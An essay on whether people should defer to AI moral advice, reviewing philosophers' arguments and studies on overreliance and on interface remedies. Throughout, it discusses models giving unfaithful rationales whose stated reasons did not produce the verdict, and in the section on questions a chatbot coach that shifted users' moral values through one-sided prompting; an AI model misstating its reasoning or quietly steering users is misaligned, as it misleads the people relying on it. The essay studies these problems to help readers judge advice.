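Officials who review AI recommendations are supposed to question them before acting. Nobody requires this of a landlord who consults a model, and the landlord may simply defer to its verdict. Philosophers have long disagreed about what, if anything, is wrong with deferring to others on moral questions. Most of them were thinking of human advisers, but their arguments also apply to chatbots. Some of these arguments depend on whether the adviser's stated reasons are the real ones.

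### The case against deference

Hills (2013) observes in *Moral Testimony* that someone wondering whether to eat meat can take a friend's word that animals suffer, but it seems odd for them to accept that eating meat is wrong on the friend's word alone. Hills calls a moral claim that comes without reasons *pure moral testimony*. A bare recommendation from an AI system is an example. The puzzle is why anyone should hesitate to accept such a claim if it could give them knowledge.

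Hills's answer is that they would miss out on *moral understanding*, which she defines by six abilities. Suppose that evicting the tenant is wrong because the tenant did not cause the hardship. A landlord who understands this can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why eviction is wrong
- explain it in their own words
- work out from the cause of the hardship that eviction is wrong
- reach the right verdict in a similar case, from a similar reason
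- give the right reason on learning that eviction is wrong
- give the right reason for the verdict in a similar case

A landlord who has only heard "don't evict" may be unable to do any of this, and won't know what to do when the next tenant falls behind. Hills also thinks that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because someone told him to, he does the right thing, but on her view his act has no moral worth.

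In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) centers her objection on this ideal of acting for the right reasons. She argues that it explains cases involving artificial moral advisers better than the rival view that people who defer are being inauthentic.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, doubts that people who defer must act for the wrong reasons. Suppose Bobby and Sally both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally does it because lying is wrong. Howell thinks Sally acts for the right reason even though she learned it by deferring. Hills could reply that Sally still doesn't know what makes lying wrong.

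Howell thinks the problem with deferring lies in the person's character. He imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. He thinks something would be missing even if users knew the app was reliable. A generous person believes in giving, is inclined to give and feels good about it, and these reinforce one another, but the app supplies only the belief. Howell compares this to learning from a knowledgeable friend that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, then feeling nothing on hearing it. A belief taken from the app may also stay isolated from the person's other views, which makes it hard to apply to new cases or defend to others.

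Most of this literature concerns moral claims made without reasons, whereas AI systems usually give a rationale. Even an unfaithful rationale could supply the understanding that Hills finds missing, because moral understanding is a grasp of why the verdict is right, which can differ from why the model gave it. But the reasons have to be correct, and the reader has to grasp them well enough to use them in the next case.

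Howell compares two invented characters, Urkel and Ursula. Urkel can explain and justify moral verdicts at length, but he has no moral intuitions, so he gets his basic premises from Google Morals. Ursula reliably does and feels the right thing but can't say much about why. Howell thinks Urkel lacks something important that Ursula has, and a better-written rationale would not give it to him.

### The case for deference

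Neither Hills nor Howell claims that deferring is always wrong. Hills retells an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones argues that Peter should accept women's judgment that a man is sexist even when he can't see why. Hills compares people with poor moral judgment to people who can't drink in moderation. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one should not copy them.

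Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. People often ask for moral advice, usually for good reasons, and Sliwa sees no relevant difference between relying on advice and relying on testimony.

She also explains why the philosophers' examples seem so odd. In some, a person doesn't know that killing innocent people is wrong, which would be troubling however they settled the question. Others concern questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, that are so disputed that a reliable adviser is hard to find. In still others, the person seems to be avoiding responsibility. Hills accepts that these features explain some of the unease but doubts that they explain all of it.

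The strongest argument for deference is that it can reduce the risk of doing wrong. In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise this risk, all else being equal, which can require them to defer to an adviser who is more likely to be right. Suppose the landlord judges such cases correctly 70% of the time and an adviser does so 85% of the time. Following the adviser would halve the risk of a wrong decision, from 30% to 15%. A mistake would mostly harm the tenant, so the landlord can hardly justify the extra risk as a chance to grow morally.

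Enoch also offers an explanation for the unease. A decent landlord has a general wish to do what is right, but is also upset that this particular tenant might lose their home. Accepting a verdict on trust engages the general wish and may not engage the concern for the tenant. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about opaque evidence in moral matters generally, including testimony.

Howell's argument is largely compatible with the objections. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, grants that testimony gives knowledge at best and not understanding, but points out that what is less than ideal need not be bad. Howell allows that people should perhaps almost always defer when finding the answer themselves would be burdensome. On these views, the landlord would lose something by deferring to a more reliable adviser but should often do it anyway. Deferring to a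 model that is no more reliable than the landlord would bring the same loss without the gain in reliability. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the whole suspicion of moral deference to the oddity of deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself.

### Whether AI advice is good enough

Some evidence suggests that AI advice is very good. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes a blind comparison that Meincke and colleagues ran before their main experiment on advice from GPT-4 and the columnist Appiah. The raters were 18 ethics experts (four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics), 69 MBA students and 100 people recruited online. They read Appiah's answer to a published dilemma, GPT-4's answer or both, without knowing who had written them. All three groups rated the advice highly overall, and even the experts found neither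 source clearly more useful. The online participants preferred the AI's advice 59.6% of the time.

One of the researchers, Christian Terwiesch, concludes that everyone now has access to ethical advice of the highest quality. He adds that people can ask a model how a liberal, a conservative or the pope would see their problem. This is a substantial benefit for someone who has no wise friend to consult. Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to the "cultural average" it had found. An average of many people's views may well be more sensible than one person's, but it would also contain any prejudice that most of them share.

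The experts' ratings are better evidence than those of the general public, but they measure how useful the advice seemed and not whether the verdict was right. They also do not show whether GPT-4 would have given the same verdict if the reader had described the dilemma differently. Inconsistency limits how reliable a model can be. If a model gives two different verdicts on the same case, at least one of them is wrong, so across both versions of the question:

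Highest possible accuracy = 1 − (share of cases with conflicting verdicts) / 2

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of verdicts changed. If each story has one correct verdict, the models were right at most 89% of the time across the two formats. Their accuracy could be far lower, since a model can give the same wrong verdict in both formats. But a model that is right almost 89% of the time might still judge better than the landlord, and there is no answer key to check this against.

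### Four uses of a rationale

An unfaithful rationale can hide what kind of deference is taking place. Howell sees no problem with deferring on the facts behind a moral question, such as whether an animal can suffer. He is more troubled when people let an adviser weigh values they already hold, as when a believer asks a priest whether honesty or honouring one's parents should come first, and most troubled when they take the values themselves from the adviser. For example, a landlord may read in a model's rationale that their concern for a tenant was balanced against their mortgage. If the wording of the question actually decided the verdict, the landlord has not delegated the weighing of those values, because no such weighing produced the verdict.

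Landes and colleagues say we can avoid deferring by judging the reasons "by our own lights". In their example, a friend advises you not to buy a downhill mountain bike because you only want to ride five flat miles to work. Once you see the point, it doesn't matter whether you trust the friend. They argue that people can rationally learn from someone who is lying or has no interest in the truth, and so from a language model. If so, a reader who weighs the reasons need not care whether they are faithful. Whether this argument holds depends on what the reader wants the rationale for.

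Landes and colleagues are largely right about how to judge this verdict. If it is unfair to take away someone's home over a hardship they did not cause, that is true whether or not this reason produced the model's answer. A landlord who had overlooked the point learns something by reading it.

**Predicting the next verdict.** To predict the model's verdict on a second tenant, someone needs to know which factors actually drive its answers. An unfaithful rationale misstates those factors, so a model can cite an attractive principle and still fail the like-cases test. The rationale can still help somewhat if it leaves out one factor but names others that matter. A landlord who accepts the stated reason can also apply it to the second tenant without the model's help. The landlord may then have learned something about fairness from the rationale, while still misunderstanding how the model reaches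 its verdicts.

Weighing the reasons for a verdict carefully does not help a reader find hidden bias. In the nurse example from Matton and colleagues, a reader could have accepted every factor the explanations cited. A manager might approve each of a hundred such recommendations on its merits and never notice that they favoured women. The bias appears only in the pattern of verdicts, and plausible reasons make people less likely to look for a pattern.

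An agency or company that answers for a system's decision has to give the reason that decided the case. Otherwise an appeal will address the wrong reason, as with the refused rent grant. The landlord's situation is different, because it is the landlord who owes the tenant a justification. Howell observes that people feel let down when someone defends a moral claim by pointing to an authority instead of giving moral reasons. A landlord who has thought about the model's argument and acted on it can honestly offer it to the tenant, even if it didn't produce the model's verdict. But if the landlord merely followed the verdict, repeating an unfaithful argument gives the tenant reasons that produced neither the verdict nor the landlord's decision.

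An unfaithful rationale can help a reader judge the verdict and justify their own decision, but it is a poor guide to how the system reached that verdict. The benefits also depend on readers weighing the reasons, and the trolley and laptop experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

### What the existence of an argument proves

Readers who don't examine a rationale closely may still be reassured that the model could produce one. A simple calculation shows how little this reassurance is worth when a model can argue well for almost anything. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a reader thinks a verdict is as likely to be right as wrong, and that the model produces a plausible argument for 95% of right verdicts and 90% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

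P(right | plausible argument) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The model fails to produce a plausible argument for 5% of right verdicts and 10% of wrong ones. A reader who starts out thinking a verdict has a 50% chance of being right should therefore raise that to only about 51% after seeing a plausible argument, but lower it to about 33% after seeing a feeble one. Landes and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, in that absurd reasons lowered reliance but good ones did not significantly raise it.

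The model's reliability matters much more than whether it gives a plausible argument. If a reader knew that the model was right 80% of the time on such questions, a bare recommendation would justify raising their confidence in the verdict from 50% to 80%. A plausible argument would add less than one percentage point. People who follow a bare recommendation as readily as a reasoned one may therefore be giving the existence of an argument about the right weight. If they make a mistake, it is to assume a level of reliability that nobody has established.

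Checking the content can add more, depending on how visible the flaws are. Park and colleagues found error-reporting rates of 15.5% for clean reasoning, 39.4% for reasoning with a missing step and 69.0% for reasoning with a contradiction. Suppose that readers report errors at these rates, that arguments for right verdicts are clean and that every plausible argument for a wrong verdict has the same kind of flaw.

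| Flaw in arguments for wrong verdicts | Probability that the verdict is right if the reader finds no error |
|---|---|
| None that a reader could see | 51% |
| A missing step | 60% |
| A contradiction | 74% |

The top row describes the landlord's situation, in which closer reading does not improve the odds.

The content of a rationale can also help in ways this calculation leaves out. The model might mention that the council offers emergency grants for rent arrears, which the landlord could confirm with a phone call. This might settle the question by letting the landlord recover the rent without evicting anyone. A true and relevant fact is useful even if the model mentioned it only to support a verdict it was already going to give.

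### When every stated reason is true

A reader can check each reason, find them all true and relevant, and still reach the wrong conclusion because the model left out the reasons on the other side. Suppose a landlord is deciding whether to evict a tenant, and there are ten considerations of equal weight, five for eviction and five against. The model lists three, all against. If it had picked three at random, the chance of all three being against eviction would have been one in 12 (5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8), so a landlord who took them for a fair sample would reasonably conclude that the case against eviction was much stronger. But a model that set out to defend its verdict could always find three reasons against eviction, or three in favour if the question had been worded differently.

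When a rationale mentions no objections, this suggests that the model looked for them and found nothing serious, but only if the rationale faithfully records an even-handed assessment. If the model wrote it to support a verdict it had already reached, the omission is almost no evidence about whether serious objections exist. Readers can't judge for themselves what an argument leaves out unless they already know the other side, even though Landes and colleagues are right that the merit of a point doesn't depend on who makes it.

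Readers often already know the opposing arguments, as with the trolley and laptop dilemmas. One-sided reasons are more likely to mislead them on unfamiliar questions, where they also most need advice. Faithful reasons alone would not protect them, because a model might have considered only one side. But an accurate record of its reasoning would at least show them what it had failed to consider.

Discussion may protect readers better than a single reply. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that people mostly defer to from cooperative testimony, which it argues can produce moral understanding. A landlord practises the abilities on Hills's list by raising objections with the model and asking how the argument applies to a second tenant, but not by asking only for a verdict.

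### How often people ask for a verdict

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, measured how often people ask a model to judge a personal question for them, which the researchers call using the model as an oracle. For example, "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" asks for a verdict, while "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" asks for help reaching one. The researchers used a language model to classify about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. They found that more than 90% of the personal questions about what to believe, including moral judgments, asked for a verdict, compared with about 45% of those about what to do.

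The researchers also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle questions rose steadily. People more often asked the model to make a decision and less often asked it to set out options.

These figures cover only how people ask, so they don't measure how people respond to the answer. Most people would also ask a friend the blunter question about the manager, and then argue with the reply. The category also includes many requests that don't involve moral deference, such as asking the model to write a text message or plan an evening. The 52 donors regularly used AI for personal matters and were willing to share data about their chats, so they may not be typical.

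The donors also misjudged their own habits. Before seeing an analysis of their messages, they ranked weighing up perspectives on a moral judgment as their second most common use out of eight, but in their messages it came seventh. The most common use was having the model decide for them, which they had ranked fourth. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly identified their own most frequent use.

After seeing the analysis, 35 participants expressed surprise, and 19 said they intended to rely less on AI in this way. One wondered whether they were handing their autonomy to ChatGPT because they felt overwhelmed by decisions. The analysis had labelled such questions "Tell me what to think or do", which may have encouraged regret. The study did not check whether anyone later changed their behaviour.

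Cheng and colleagues also found that oracle questions were more common among people who saw AI as warm, and that models biased towards a particular perspective led users to ask more such questions. Yet few of the donors said they wanted a model to decide for them. When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, six leaned towards being told what to do, 22 leaned towards help with reaching their own conclusion, and 24 preferred an equal balance of the two.

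## Ways to help people judge a verdict and its reasons

Designers have tried to help people reach their own conclusions by changing when an AI's answer appears and what accompanies it. Most tests of these changes used questions with known answers, so researchers could count how much bad advice and how much good advice the changes led people to reject.

### Deciding first or pausing

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer, such as a checklist a doctor completes before making a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a substitute. Some gave their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others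 saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had a forcing step. They found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people who had a forcing step. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

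Across all the meals, the two groups with AI were about equally accurate (57% with a forcing step and 56% without one). This implies that the forcing steps made people slightly worse at using the AI's correct suggestions. People also found the system more complex with these steps. On the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, the steps significantly improved results when the AI was wrong only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

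Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

People who answer a moral question before reading advice can still be swayed by it. In two of the three studies by Landes and colleagues, and in the trolley experiment by Tamura and colleagues, participants gave their own view of the dilemma before they read any advice, and many still changed their answers afterward. Neither team included a group that saw the advice straight away, so deciding first may still have weakened the advice's influence.

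### Counter-explanations when trust is high

A *counter-explanation* gives reasons why the AI's own answer might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested showing these to people when their trust in the AI was highest. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each made 30 diagnoses. After every question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Without any remedy, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

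In one version, the AI added a counter-explanation whenever trust rose above 8. At those moments, overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than in a group that never saw counter-explanations, and final decisions were 8% to 20% more accurate. The sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates fell by 19% to 36%. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 38%, comes from a different remedy, which gave people reasons in favour of the AI's answer when their trust was low.

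Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them every time. With an overconfident AI, high-trust users did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Making people wait ten seconds before they could accept the advice also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

Each group had only 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. The main comparison also covers only moments of high trust. A counter-explanation can change who still reports high trust a few questions later, so the people compared may have differed in other ways.

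This remedy would be difficult to use for the landlord. The system has to know how much someone trusts it, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer this accurately from people's behaviour, so they had to keep asking participants. Their participants could also adjust their trust after seeing the right answer to each question, but nobody can show the landlord a right answer.

### Warnings, highlighted words and unstated answers

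Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three simpler remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms:

- plain advice with a short explanation
- the same advice with a reminder to verify it
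- the same advice with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red
- an argument for the answer that never stated the answer itself

The LSAT advice was right about half the time. The table covers cases where it differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
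| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer unstated | 58% | 37% |

All three remedies reduced overreliance in at least some comparisons, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. The exception was the reminder, which significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice that people followed (p = .04). That result is fragile because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the reminder had no such effect on the jar estimates. People might also stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the groups.

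Rejecting good advice does more harm overall as the adviser improves. Suppose a person and an AI disagree 100 times and the AI is right 80 times. If the rates in the table held, highlighting would lead the person to reject about four more pieces of bad advice and about 11 more of good advice.

On the jar estimates, leaving the answer unstated also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt, because they had to finish the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards a helpful estimate fell from 91% to 67%.

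Designers could also make a rationale sound less confident, since people reported more errors in hedged reasoning than in confident reasoning, though some of those reports were probably false alarms.

### Evidence in place of explanations

Links to sources reduced overreliance in the Theta experiment by Kim and colleagues, even though most participants never clicked one. *Show me the evidence* made the evidence easier to reach. Its 208 participants judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. They could open two documents in the same window before choosing to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

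Almost everyone read some of the evidence, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often they used the verdict. Explanations seemed to replace some of the reading, since 83% of people without one opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got explanations.

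Every group had access to the evidence, so the study can't show that the evidence helped people reject wrong verdicts. Participants could also choose more research without penalty whenever they had doubts, whereas the landlord eventually has to decide.

This remedy suits the factual side of a policy question, such as how rent caps have worked in other cities, but it can't settle a conflict of values. Evidence also doesn't show how the AI reached its verdict, though good evidence can be very useful to a reader even if the AI ignored it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the fact-checking study, distinguishes an explanation's *utility*, or whether it helps people achieve a goal, from its faithfulness.

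### Saying "I don't know"

People can also withhold judgment, but they rarely do so once an AI has offered an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

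In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined.

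| Experiment | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment rule stated once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| AI on request, reminder at every question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| AI shown automatically, reminder at every question | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Payment made people with AI decline more often in the last two of the three experiments, but had no significant effect on this in the first. Even with reminders, they declined far less often than people without AI. In the second experiment in the table, payment also led people to ask for advice on fewer questions (4.5 out of six, down from 5.3) and raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 11% to 16%.

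The payment rule suggests why the effect was so small. If p is the chance that an answer is right:

Expected payment for answering = 10p − 10(1 − p) cents

This is above zero whenever p is greater than 50%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people who had AI advice and were paid for accuracy were 73.5% confident on average, so answering looked worthwhile to them. Paying for accuracy makes people weigh the risk of an error, but they don't learn from it that their adviser is usually wrong.

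The experiments did not involve moral questions or vary whether the AI gave reasons. But they suggest that adding an "undecided" button to a moral adviser would achieve little by itself, since participants could decline every time and rarely did. Paying people for accuracy isn't possible when there are no known correct answers.

### Both sides, no verdict or questions

The remaining remedies are better suited to moral and policy questions, but several are proposals or have been tested only in part. *Show me the evidence* describes one proposal, "evaluative AI", in which a system gives the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The landlord would see the case for eviction next to the case for letting the tenant stay. That would protect against a rationale that gives only one side's reasons.

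Tamura and colleagues tested roughly half of this approach by showing people a case against the judgment they had just made. About a third changed sides. Opposing arguments can therefore change minds, but this doesn't show that people judge better after seeing both sides. A two-sided answer can also mislead. If eight of ten equally important considerations favour the tenant, listing two points on each side makes the question look evenly balanced.

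The model could also decline to give a verdict. Krügel and colleagues suggest that developers could train chatbots to do this for moral dilemmas, but they note that a chatbot may fail to recognise a dilemma, and that so many everyday decisions have a moral side that it might have to refuse too often to be of much use. A refusal could also deprive the landlord of useful facts, such as that a council grant exists for rent arrears, though a model could supply those facts and still withhold its verdict. This resembles leaving the answers unstated on the LSAT questions, although there the argument still pointed to one answer.

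Giving people a verdict without its reasons would probably not help, because bare recommendations moved people about as much as reasoned advice did in the trolley experiment. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot did not stop it from influencing them either. Krügel and colleagues therefore also propose teaching people how chatbots work and helping them develop firmer moral views. They did not test whether this makes people harder to sway.

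A model could also ask the landlord questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, though people found them more helpful. Asking both kinds brought no clear benefit.

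These questions directed people's attention to weaknesses in the AI's work. Questions about a user's own moral views can steer the user instead. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot shifted people's moral ratings. The researchers had told it to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" and to raise considerations through questions and comparisons, without judging the user. If a model asks the landlord "How would you feel if you lost your home?" but never mentions the mortgage, its questions favor the tenant.

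### Showing what happens when the question is reworded

None of these remedies shows the reader whether the stated reasons produced the verdict, because the text would look the same either way. A counter-explanation can be as unfaithful as the explanation it challenges, and a landlord who pauses for ten seconds still can't see that the model tends to answer "no". To find out whether the reasons are faithful, someone has to change the question and see how the model responds.

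An interface could do this automatically. When the landlord asks for advice, the system would put the question to the model many times in two wordings and show the results. With invented numbers, the landlord might see this:

| Question | Verdict "evict" | Verdict "keep the tenant" |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I evict the tenant?" | 2 out of 20 | 18 out of 20 |
| "Should I let the tenant stay?" | 17 out of 20 | 3 out of 20 |

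This runs the counterfactual test for the reader. The facts about the tenant are the same in both rows, so a rationale that mentions only those facts omits something that affected the verdict. The landlord would still not know whether to evict, but would know to give the model's verdict little weight.

The system would have to run the test itself, because a model's own account of what would change its answer is unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tended to suggest changes so large that they revealed little about how the model decides. When models tried to keep the changes small, the changes often failed to alter the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models do better, but that some prompts made these accounts less faithful while making them look more convincing.

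Repeating the question without rewording it would not be enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost perfectly consistent on the original question about the Ajay River, and only the reversed question revealed its tendency to answer "no". Repetition could even increase misplaced trust. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), participants saw several answers to the same prompt, and some took agreement between them as a sign of accuracy. One said ten outputs offered "a little bit more confirmation".

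The display needs repetition for a different reason, which is to separate the effect of the wording from chance:

Effect of rewording = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change when the same question is repeated

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 24.3% of verdicts changed when they told the story from another point of view. At least 7.5% changed when they asked again without changing the story, so the new point of view accounted for at most about 17 percentage points.

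The display above would take 40 answers instead of one, which uses more computing power and may make the reader wait. The choice of rewordings also matters, because a small change in wording can change the question. A good adviser might answer "Must I evict the tenant?" and "May I evict the tenant?" differently. As with any counterfactual test, a stable verdict is less informative than a changed one.

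This display is a proposal, but researchers could test it even on moral questions that have no answer key. They would sort a model's verdicts into those that change when the question is reworded and those that don't, then show both kinds to people with and without the display. If the display works, people who see it should follow the changeable verdicts less often than people who don't, and the stable ones about as often. If they follow both kinds less often, the display has only made them more suspicious of the model.
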